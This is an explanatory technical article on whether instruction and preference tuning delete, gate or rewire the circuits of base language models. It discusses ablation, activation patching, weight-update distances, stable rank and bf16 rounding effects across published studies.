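# Does Instruction Tuning Delete or Gate the Circuits of a Base Model?

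## What it would mean for tuning to delete, gate or rewire a circuit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers usually turn one into a chat assistant in two stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions if its training text contained such lists. Developers then train the same network further on a much smaller collection of example answers and human judgements. The resulting chat model responds to requests in a conversational format and refuses some of them.

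Instruction tuning's effect on a model's output is easy to see, but its effect inside the network is harder to establish. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, describe the inside of a network in terms of circuits. A circuit is the set of connected components that carries out a given behaviour, such as recalling a capital city or copying a name from earlier in the text. When a chat model no longer does something its base model did, tuning may have deleted the circuit from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or gated it, leaving it in place but idle. When a chat model still behaves as its base model did, tuning may have rewired the circuit so that other components now do the work. The difference between a deleted circuit and an idle one matters in practice because an unusual prompt or a little further training can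 reactivate an idle circuit, whereas the model has to relearn a deleted one.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) that passes upward through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added. At the top, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Because the contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, even many layers above it.

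Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads that work independently, each adding its own output to the stream. A head has two halves. Its QK weights (for query and key) decide which tokens it reads, and its OV weights (for output and value) decide what it writes once it has read them. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the score that a head at position $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

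$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two residual stream vectors and $d$ is the head's dimension. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then writes $\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$, a weighted average of what its OV weights make of each token. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens to read is completely separable from what the head does with them. Training can therefore change one and leave the other alone, and the whole distinction between deleting and gating a head depends on that.

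The other block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each token separately and holds about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read it as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it fires, and a value vector $v_i$, which it then adds to the stream. The function $f$ is typically ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, or something close to it. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the passages that activated each most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key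 in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range; others responded to a single word at the end of the text. In the upper layers, the values sometimes matched a plausible next token. For one neuron in layer 15, the value vector gave "each" the highest score, and "each" was the next word in 68% of the neuron's top 50 passages. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so most neurons in an ordinary base model are inactive at any given moment, even before tuning.

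### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good answers. As in pretraining, the objective is to raise the probability of each next token, here applied to the tokens of the answer. Developers add special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the chat model learns its new behavior with those markers present. People also use "instruction tuning" loosely for the whole process that turns a base model into a chat model, which is often released with the label "instruct" or "IT".

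Preference tuning usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or an automatic judge prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair it minimises $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\Delta_w$ is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since DPO began, $\Delta_l$ is the same for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its starting point. The open OLMo 2 models have public checkpoints for the base model, the model after instruction tuning,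 the model after DPO and the final chat model, so researchers can compare them stage by stage.

All these objectives depend only on the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, so they create little pressure to remove a mechanism that has already stopped affecting the output on the training prompts. In a ReLU neuron, for example, the gradient for the value vector is proportional to the neuron's activation. If the neuron is inactive on every training prompt, that gradient is zero, and the value vector changes only through any weight decay the developers apply. This gives some reason, before any experiment, to expect that tuning leaves many unused mechanisms in place. However, tuning could still alter a neuron's value vector before the neuron becomes inactive.

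### Deletion, gating and rewiring

Deletion means that the weights can no longer carry out the computation on any input. Gating means that the computation remains in the weights, but tuning has changed when or how strongly the model uses it. Rewiring means that different components or connections carry out the behaviour after tuning. Researchers do not always consider all three. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), for example, frame the question as a choice between rewiring and gating in their title, *Rewired or Gated?*

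A small example shows how deletion differs from gating. Suppose an attention head at the end of a prompt can read from four tokens, one of which is "Paris". Its OV weights copy what it reads, which makes "Paris" a more likely next token. "Paris" has an attention score of 4, and the other three tokens each have a score of 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, "Paris" gets 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95%, of the head's attention.

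Tuning would delete the head's function if it set the OV weights to zero. The head would still put 95% of its attention on "Paris", but it would write nothing on this or any other prompt, whatever its attention did.

Tuning would instead gate the head if it left the OV weights alone and changed the score of "Paris" to $4 - 4c$, where $c$ is 1 when the residual stream carries a trace of the chat markers and 0 otherwise. On a chat prompt, all four tokens then score 0 and each gets 25% of the attention. The head copies "Paris" at about a quarter of its former strength, along with equal amounts of three irrelevant tokens, so the model will probably predict something else. On a prompt without the markers, the score is 4 again, "Paris" gets 95% of the attention, and the head copies it exactly as it did in the base model.

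The dependence on $c$ need not come from the head's own weights. Tuning may have changed the head's QK weights, or it may have changed an earlier layer, which now writes something into the stream that no longer matches "Paris". In the second case, the head's weights are identical in the two models, so comparing them would show no difference even though the head's behaviour has changed completely.

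The example is too simple in one respect, because a head with 25% of its attention on "Paris" is turned down but far from off. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Real models instead put the attention on the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, in an optimal transformer and under fairly mild geometric conditions, this is the only way to switch a head off entirely. If we add such a first token to the example with a score of 8, it takes 98% of the attention and leaves "Paris" with under 2%, even though the score of "Paris" is still 4 and the OV weights are intact.

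Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that base models can gate attention heads without any tuning. Head 25 in layer 16 of the base version of Llama 2-7B is active on text from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and dormant on text from Wikipedia. Tuning could therefore extend a gating mechanism that the model had already learned in pretraining.

The same reasoning applies to MLP neurons. If a neuron's input matches its key with a strength of 3, the neuron adds three times its value vector to the residual stream. If tuning shifts the input slightly so that the match becomes −0.5, ReLU returns zero and the neuron adds nothing, even though its value vector hasn't changed. The claim that preference tuning bypasses capabilities instead of removing them is a claim about this kind of gating.

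A circuit has been rewired if different components now produce the same behaviour. For example, the chat model might still answer "Paris", but with a head three layers higher doing the copying. The original head may have been deleted, gated or given another function. Rewiring can therefore occur alongside deletion or gating, which describe what happened to the original components.

The hypotheses lead to different expectations:

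| | Deletion | Gating | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The OV or value weights lose the part that did the writing, or the reading side can no longer respond to anything | The writing weights stay almost as they were; changes appear in QK weights, in keys or in earlier layers | Changes appear in components that did not matter before, or in what connects the old ones |
| Switching off the old components in the chat model | No effect on any prompt | Little effect where the gate is shut, the old effect where it is open | Little effect from the old components, a large one from the new (if only the connections moved, the old components still matter) |
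| Other prompts | None brings the old computation back | Some do, through the same components | The behaviour never left; the new route carries it |
| Retraining on the lost behaviour | About as slow as learning it from nothing | Fast, and the same components return to work | Nothing to relearn |

Each of these expectations can fail. Erasing a whole OV matrix requires a weight update (the chat model's weights minus the base model's) as large as the matrix itself, which would be easy to notice. But a head may use only one direction in that matrix for the behaviour in question. Removing that direction takes a much smaller update, so a small overall change doesn't rule out the deletion of something specific. Fast retraining doesn't rule out partial deletion either, because a model with half a circuit left would also relearn faster than a model with none.

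### How researchers find the components that matter

The most direct test is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and see what gets worse. They can replace its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many texts (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the rest of the network. Researchers can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure what share of the full model's performance remains. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, call this share faithfulness and use it to compare models before and after tuning.

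Ablation can make an important head look less important than it is, because some models have backup heads. These heads normally contribute little, but they compensate when researchers remove certain other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss.

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on one prompt, say "The Colosseum is in", and save its internal states. They then run it on "The Louvre is in" and overwrite one component's state with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The test gives no information about components that handle, say, the language of the sentence, because both prompts share it. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the component is sufficient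 to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these two tests often give different answers. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but breaking A alone removes it. A refinement called path patching lets the overwritten state affect only one chosen later component, which tests the connection between the two components.

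Patching also works between models, as Prakash and colleagues showed by moving states from tuned models into their common base model. It would distinguish gating from deletion in the "Paris" head. Forcing the base model's attention pattern onto the chat model's head would make it copy "Paris" again if tuning had gated the head, but the head would still write nothing if tuning had erased its OV weights.

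Patching each of a thousand heads separately takes a lot of compute, so many studies use attribution scores, which estimate all the effects at once. The basic method multiplies the difference in a component's activation between two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that component. A common version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts to improve the estimate. Because the scores are still estimates, researchers normally check the highest-scoring components by ablation.

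Researchers then compare two models by measuring how much their lists of top-scoring components overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two top-10 lists that share 8 heads contain 12 different heads between them, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Sharing 9 heads gives 9/11, or 0.82, and sharing 5 gives 5/15, or 0.33. Node overlap applies this measure to heads, and edge overlap applies it to connections. High node overlap with low edge overlap would suggest that tuning kept the same heads but changed the connections between them.

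Such overlap scores need a baseline, and chance is too low. Two random lists of 10 heads from a model with 1,000 would share 0.1 heads on average, so almost any real overlap exceeds it. A better baseline is the overlap between rankings of the same, unchanged model. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) ranked the heads of one chat model, Qwen3-8B, by their direct contribution to refusal, then repeatedly resampled his 24 pairs of prompts. The top-10 lists overlapped by 0.66. An overlap of 0.67 between a base model and a chat model could therefore mean that tuning replaced two of the top ten heads or none of them. The noise depends on the ranking method, however. When Frank ranked heads by the effect of intervening on them, the overlap under resampling rose to 0.92.

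### Why the terms are hard to test

A head rarely belongs to only one behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLP blocks scored with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

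Finding the same heads ranked highest before and after tuning is weak evidence that a task's circuit survived, because the model may need those heads for everything. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to their task. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But these circuits are unstable. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the other examples. The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. Two methods applied to the same task in the same model produced head-and-block circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, so a comparison between a base and a chat model means little unless the researchers used the same method for both.

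Researchers use "gating" in at least three senses. It can mean a change in gain, where the same heads do the same job more weakly or more strongly, as Pandere and colleagues use it. It can mean changed attention, as in the "Paris" example and in the head that Guo and colleagues found. Frank uses "gate" for a separate component, a head in the middle of the network that triggers later heads, which amplify the signal towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B this trigger head contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads on that score, yet ablating it weakens five of the six later heads he tested. A study that looked only at the heads with the largest direct contribution would miss it. Evidence for gating in one sense is not evidence for the others. For example, a trigger head could itself be a new part that tuning added, and finding one would not establish whether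 the circuit it controls is still whole.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, scored the heads of 14 base and tuned models for signs of inactivity and found evidence that fine-tuning changes attention behaviour little or not at all. This counts against the idea that tuning gates off heads wholesale. Tuning could still change a few heads, or change heads only on particular prompts, because either change would barely affect a distribution over hundreds of heads.

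The same study shows why ablation on a fixed set of prompts cannot establish deletion. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive in a given context, and the researchers could set them to zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within one percentage point. The inactive heads differed from input to input, so few of them can be permanently dead. A researcher who tested the Llama 2 head from Guo and colleagues only on Wikipedia text would have wrongly concluded that it was useless, because it matters on code. Heimersheim and Nanda point out more generally that patching results apply only to the prompts used in the experiment.

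Deletion is therefore easier to refute than to prove. A single prompt that makes the old components perform their original function refutes it, while repeated failures to find one only make deletion more plausible, since an untried prompt might still work. Proving deletion requires showing from the weights that no possible input could make the components produce their old output. This is trivial for an OV matrix full of zeros, but nobody has a practical way to do it for a circuit spread over dozens of heads and MLP blocks, each slightly changed.

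## How far and in which directions the weights move

Anyone with the weights of a base model and its chat model can compute the weight update by subtracting the first from the second. The update includes every change that tuning made, and measuring it requires no prompts, so it doesn't miss components that are inactive on the prompts a researcher chose. But finding out what the changes do takes further work.

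### Distances between released models

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the update in eight pairs of base and chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For a base matrix $W$ and its chat counterpart $W'$, the two measures are

$$\cos(W, W') = \frac{\langle W, W' \rangle}{\|W\|_F\,\|W'\|_F}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\|W' - W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}$$

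Here $\langle W, W' \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and sums the products, and $\|W\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A cosine of 1 means tuning at most rescaled the matrix, and a cosine of 0 means the two matrices are unrelated. The relative distance $\epsilon$ is the size of the update as a fraction of the size of the base matrix. Wang averages both measures over the matrices in a layer, and the small vectors that rescale the layer's inputs count as much as the large matrices in that average.

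The cosine was at least 0.99 in every layer of all eight pairs. The average $\epsilon$ ranged from 0.006 in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.156 in Llama-3.2-1B. It was 0.011 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.015 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.045 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.049 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.110 in Llama-3.2-3B. Tuning still changed nearly every weight array, including all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B and all but two small ones of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B.

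These numbers are approximate. A second table in the same paper is meant to repeat the averages but lists 0.016 for Mistral-7B, 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B, and the abstract gives an upper limit of 0.13. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured only the attention and MLP matrices and got 0.078 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with Wang's 0.045. Roughly one to fifteen percent is a reasonable estimate for these eight pairs, but it does not hold for chat tuning in general. Wang's figures for older releases include 0.140 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and 0.610 for the first Gemma 2B.

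It is also unclear which part of tuning makes an update large. Wang suggests that heavier RLHF may explain the high values for Llama 3.2, but notes that architecture and data differ too. In the checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, however, Altaf found that instruction tuning moved the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO moved them by only 0.4% and the final reinforcement learning stage by 0.3%.

The high cosines are informative because nothing in the architecture ties a head to its position in a layer. Reordering the heads together with all their weights leaves the model's computation unchanged. Wang randomly reordered the heads in one layer of each of three chat models, and the cosine of the attention weights with the base model fell from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. Reordering the MLP neurons in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered the cosine from about 1 to 0.002, while the layer's output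 stayed the same up to rounding error. So a large distance between two models doesn't show that they compute different things. Since reordering lowers the cosine so much, the high cosines also show that tuning leaves heads and neurons in place. A researcher can therefore treat head 25 of layer 16 in the chat model as the descendant of the same head in the base model, and every comparison of circuits before and after tuning depends on this.

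Wang then tested whether intermediate weights also work by mixing the base and chat weights of one layer at a time in steps of a tenth, leaving the rest of the chat model unchanged, and measuring the loss on Wikipedia text. (The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, in nats, so lower is better.) In Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, no mixture in any layer raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. Llama-3.2-1B differed in its first and last layers, where mixing raised the loss by about 0.15 nats and 2.76 nats respectively. The increase in the last layer means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 16 on average.

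### Continued pretraining as a larger move

Developers also make specialist models by continuing to pretrain a base model on large amounts of code or mathematics, as they did with Qwen2.5 to make Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. Wang found cosines of only 0.53 to 0.75 between the weights of four such specialists and those of their bases. In the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Coder and Math, mixing base weights into a single layer raised the loss by up to 9.09 nats for Coder and 6.52 for Math. Coder's loss rose by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of its 28 layers.

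The relative distances for these models don't fit the cosines. For two matrices of equal norm, the relative distance is $\epsilon = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so Coder-1.5B's cosine of 0.70 implies a distance of about 0.77, but Wang gives 0.36. The distances for two other specialists are too low by about half, and only the figure for Coder-7B, 0.831, fits. Wang may have divided by the sum of the two norms instead of the base norm, which would halve the result. Altaf measured relative distances of 0.92 for Coder-1.5B and 1.56 for Math-1.5B, so the first update is about as large as the base weights and the second is larger.

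The interpolation test also probably overstates the contrast. When Wang replaced all the layers of Llama-3.2-1B's chat version with base layers, the loss was 5.91 nats. No working base model predicts Wikipedia that badly, so the mixture apparently kept the chat model's token embeddings and output layer, which no longer fitted the layers between them. The same mismatch would inflate the figures for the specialists. Even so, continued pretraining on this scale moves the weights far enough that it could have deleted almost anything. The distance alone doesn't show that it did, since reordering heads produces an even larger distance without deleting anything.

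### What a small distance rules out

A small change in the weights rules out some kinds of deletion. Suppose a layer's attention output matrix serves 32 heads of equal strength. Setting one head's share to zero changes the matrix by $1/\sqrt{32}$ of its size, or about 18%. Wang reports that the largest relative change in any single matrix is 2.9% for Mistral-7B, 1.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and 19.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. Tuning therefore can't have erased the output weights of a typical head in Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama-3.2-1B, the size of the change alone doesn't rule this out.

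Erasing a single direction takes a far smaller update. In a matrix with 4,096 directions of equal strength, erasing one changes the matrix by $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, which is about the average change in Qwen2.5-7B. Whether Mistral-7B's update is large enough depends on which of the two tables is right. An update of 1.6% is just large enough to erase a typical direction in every matrix, but 0.6% is too small. Weaker directions can be erased with smaller updates, and the average change can be small even if the change in one place is large. So for most of these models, the distances rule out wholesale deletion but not the loss of the one or two directions that a particular behaviour used.

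Small updates can also have large effects on behaviour. When Wang replaced all the layers of the Mistral-7B chat model with base layers, the model went back to continuing text instead of following instructions, although its answers stayed coherent and factually correct. The test used only 12 prompts, but this model has the smallest update in the main table.

Altaf ran the most direct test of whether the size of the weight change matters. The chat version of Qwen3-0.6B differs from its base by 12.7% of the size of the weights. Altaf added a random update of exactly the same size to each attention and MLP matrix of the base model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to 4.1% with one random draw and 4.8% with another, while the chat model scores 64.5%. Only 7 to 8% of the answers that the randomly updated models finished were right, against 63% for the original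 base model, so the drop isn't explained by the many answers that hit the length limit.

A random update of the same size destroys the model's arithmetic, so the size of the real update can't explain why arithmetic survived. The real update must have left the directions that arithmetic depends on unchanged, or changed them in a coordinated way. Altaf tested only one model on one task, with an update near the top of Wang's range, and didn't try a random change of 1%, which might do little harm.

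Altaf's numbers also cast doubt on Wikipedia loss as a measure of whether a model still works. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random update and to 50.1 with the real one, so the working chat model scores worse than the base model that the random update broke. The flat losses in Wang's interpolation test therefore show that ordinary text prediction survives the mixing of layers, but they don't show that any particular circuit does.

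Testing only in the base model's prompt format could lead a researcher to mistake a change of style for a deleted skill. When Altaf applied the real update to the base model's attention and MLP matrices and kept that format, accuracy was only 19.9%. More than half of the answers hit the length limit because the updated model wrote long explanations in the style of a chat model. Of the answers that finished, 42% were right.

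### How many directions an update uses

Since we can learn so little from the update's size, the next thing to measure is its shape. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of directions with a strength above zero. A low-rank update would suggest a small, targeted change, such as a switch that turns circuits on and off, while a high-rank update would suggest that tuning changed the whole matrix diffusely.

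Real updates always have full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use softer measures, and these give very different answers for the same matrix. Take an update with 1,000 directions, one of strength 10 and the other 999 of strength 1. A counting measure that includes every direction with at least 1% of the top strength includes all 1,000 and reports 100% of full rank. Stable rank divides the total energy (the sum of the squared strengths) by the energy of the strongest direction:

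$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

In the example this is 1,099 / 100, or about 11, which is 1.1% of full rank. Both figures are correct. The update has one strong direction and a long tail that holds most of the energy.

Interpreting either figure requires knowing its value for a random matrix. The stable rank of a large random matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns is close to $mn/(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2$. For a square matrix that is a quarter of the maximum, so a seemingly low stable rank of 20% would be near noise. Altaf tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instructions and compared the update with such a baseline. The count was 97.3% of full rank, against 99.6% for noise, which makes tuning look almost random, but the stable rank was only 9.7%, against 43.6% for noise. All thirteen released updates that Altaf measured also had a stable rank below noise, by factors of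 1.6 to 27.

The concentration of the update seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from instruction data. Altaf trained the same model on the same number of tokens of Wikipedia text, Python code and Wikipedia text with the words in random order. Stable rank was 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code, practically the same as for instructions. The scrambled text, from which a model can learn almost nothing beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%, and Altaf has no explanation for that. In a second small model the data made a measurable difference, but the stable rank for instructions fell between those for Wikipedia and code.

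Preference tuning gave an even clearer result. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. This control run used the same text but had no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control model 51%, which is about chance. The two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank, 5.3% and 5.5%.

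The updates from the real run and the control also pointed in similar directions. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two updates, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The real run overlapped with the control by 0.27 and with a second real run by 0.28, while random directions overlap by about 0.02 to 0.04. Almost all of what these measures detect therefore comes from running DPO on those texts, and very little from the preferences. The experiment used one small model that learned the preferences only weakly, and a stronger run might show a clearer effect. Still, the result suggests that the strongest directions of a DPO update may not show what the model learned from the preferences.

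The same baseline undercuts an argument that tuning is superficial. *Timber* (2025), by Wu, Yang and colleagues, reports that tuning hardly changes the effective rank of the weight matrices themselves, another measure of how evenly their strength spreads over directions. Altaf reproduced this in Qwen3-0.6B, where tuning changed effective rank by 0.13%. But the random update that ruined the model's arithmetic changed it by only 0.5%, so a small change in effective rank can't establish that the model's circuits are intact.

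The rank of an update doesn't show whether it was computed from the right base model, so that has to be checked separately. Altaf found that the weights of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B have a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two don't share a starting point. The actual parent is a checkpoint on a separate branch, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Subtracting the wrong base model still produced a stable rank of 7.7%, against 8.0% for the true update, so the rank would not have revealed the mistake.

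### Weights that do not change at all

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues made a stronger claim about the form of an update in the title of their 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. If reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the weights, the rest are the same as in the base model. That would be strong evidence against deletion in those unchanged weights, at least during this stage of training.

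Altaf reports that the same paper finds the updates to be nearly full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. An update can have few nonzero entries and still have full rank. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for example, changing every diagonal entry and nothing else alters 0.02% of the entries but affects all 4,096 directions. A small subnetwork in this sense is a set of scattered individual weights, which need not correspond to heads, neurons or circuits.

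Rounding is a more serious difficulty. Developers usually store models in bf16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is lost. A single step of DPO at Altaf's learning rate moves a weight by around 0.000005. If the training program keeps the weights themselves in bf16, every such step is rounded away, even when many steps push in the same direction. Altaf first stored the weights this way, and between 77% and 98% of them never changed. After Altaf switched to a more precise format, practically all of them changed.

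Released models show the same effect on a smaller scale. In most of the chat models that Altaf measured, 1.5 to 3.1% of the weights exactly matched the base model's. In OLMo 2 1B, DPO left 39% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 52% unchanged. The updates in those two stages were less than 0.5% of the size of the weights, while neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8%, so many small changes would have been rounded away when the developers saved the model. Altaf cites Zhu and colleagues (2025) for the general point that rounding can make reinforcement learning updates look sparse.

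Weights that rounding left unchanged still equal their base values in the stored model, which is the one people run, so they can't have lost anything. But rounding weakens the explanation that reinforcement learning selects a subnetwork and leaves the rest unchanged. If the number format erased the smaller changes, the remaining ones show only where changes were large relative to the weights. And if the unchanged weights are spread over every matrix, no attention head is entirely unchanged, so this kind of sparsity is weak evidence about any one circuit.

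### Whether tuning changes reading or writing

Deletion and gating should leave different traces in a head's reading and writing weights, so it makes sense to examine the two separately. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to relate weight changes to the parts of a transformer in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*. They developed ways to interpret the patterns in attention heads and feed-forward layers, and compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the tuned models, attention heads captured more relationships between words that involved instruction verbs. They described the feed-forward layers as rotating their pretrained knowledge towards tasks that users care about. This suggested that tuning redirects existing knowledge. But comparing a base model with its tuned version can't by itself separate the effect of the instructions from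 that of further training, and Altaf's runs on Wikipedia and code show how similar the two effects can be.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured how weight updates align with two sets of directions in the residual stream. The main input directions of a layer are the 50 along which the vectors entering it vary most. The prediction directions are the 50 along which a change to the final stream moves the model's logits most. For each set, they computed the share of the update's energy that falls within it and divided by the share expected by chance. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, 50 directions make up 1.2%, so an update with 2.4% of its energy in them scores 2.

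In 14 comparisons between base and tuned models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, updates to the query and key weights scored an average of 2.08 for the main input directions, ranging from 1.22 to 3.14. Updates to the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks scored 1.10 for the prediction directions, barely above chance.

The measurements don't support the claim that tuning changes what attention heads read but not what they write. If that claim were true, gating would be the default.

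The score doesn't depend on the size of an update, so 2.08 doesn't mean that the query and key weights changed more than the output matrices did. The two figures are also measured against different sets of directions. The updates to the output matrices scored 1.28 against the main input directions. These updates may well have a clear structure that neither set captures. Ruscio and Thompson found that during instruction tuning of OLMo-2-1B, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55 to 59% of the variation in the gradients arriving at the output matrices, but those directions were largely unrelated to the prediction directions.

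The same pattern also appears without any tuning. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000 of the ordinary pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small open model, updates to the query and key weights scored 3.30 for the main input directions. Ruscio and Thompson also trained this model in three ways for 128 steps each, after a short warm-up. The scores for the main input directions were 6.91 with Wikipedia text, 3.52 with instruction tuning and 3.74 with DPO. The output matrices scored 1.42 for the prediction directions in all three runs. The DPO run was too short to teach consistent preferences, so the differences between the runs mean little, but all three produced the pattern that had seemed specific to tuning.

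The reason lies in how gradients work. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens,

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the vector that the matrix reads at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how the loss would respond to a change in the matrix's output. For query and key weights, $a_t$ comes from the residual stream. If the stream varies mostly along a few directions, the gradient lies mostly along them too, whatever the training is meant to achieve. Ruscio and Thompson checked this by pairing each token's $\delta_t$ with the $a_t$ of a different token, which destroys any real relationship between the two. The gradient's score hardly changed, going from 10.0 to 9.8 with Wikipedia text and from 7.6 to 7.9 with instruction tuning and DPO. The optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately, then cut the score by roughly half.

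The output matrices developed differently. Early in Pythia-410M's pretraining, around step 1,000, the gradients did point towards the prediction directions, and the output weights concentrated there, with a score of 2.52 that fell to 1.30 by the end of pretraining. Instruction tuning's updates resemble those of late pretraining because it comes long after that early period. Timing is not the only factor, though, since the update to Mistral-7B's output matrices scored 1.71 when developers used a different training objective to turn it into E5-Mistral-7B, a model for text search.

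A further experiment by Ruscio and Thompson concerns what tuning could do, as opposed to what it usually does. They instruction-tuned models through adapters, small trainable matrices added to frozen weights, and restricted them to one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters in each case:

| Weights with adapters | Reduction in loss on new instruction data (nats) |
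|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.205 |
| Attention and MLP output | 0.244 |
| Value and MLP input | 0.250 |
| All of these | 0.248 |

Training only the output matrices worked as well as training all the weights, and training only the query and key weights achieved 83% of the gain. So a model can learn to respond to instructions by changing what its components write while the weights they read with stay frozen, or largely by changing where its heads attend. The instruction data doesn't require either solution. The experiment used two random seeds and measured loss instead of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the resulting models would behave alike.

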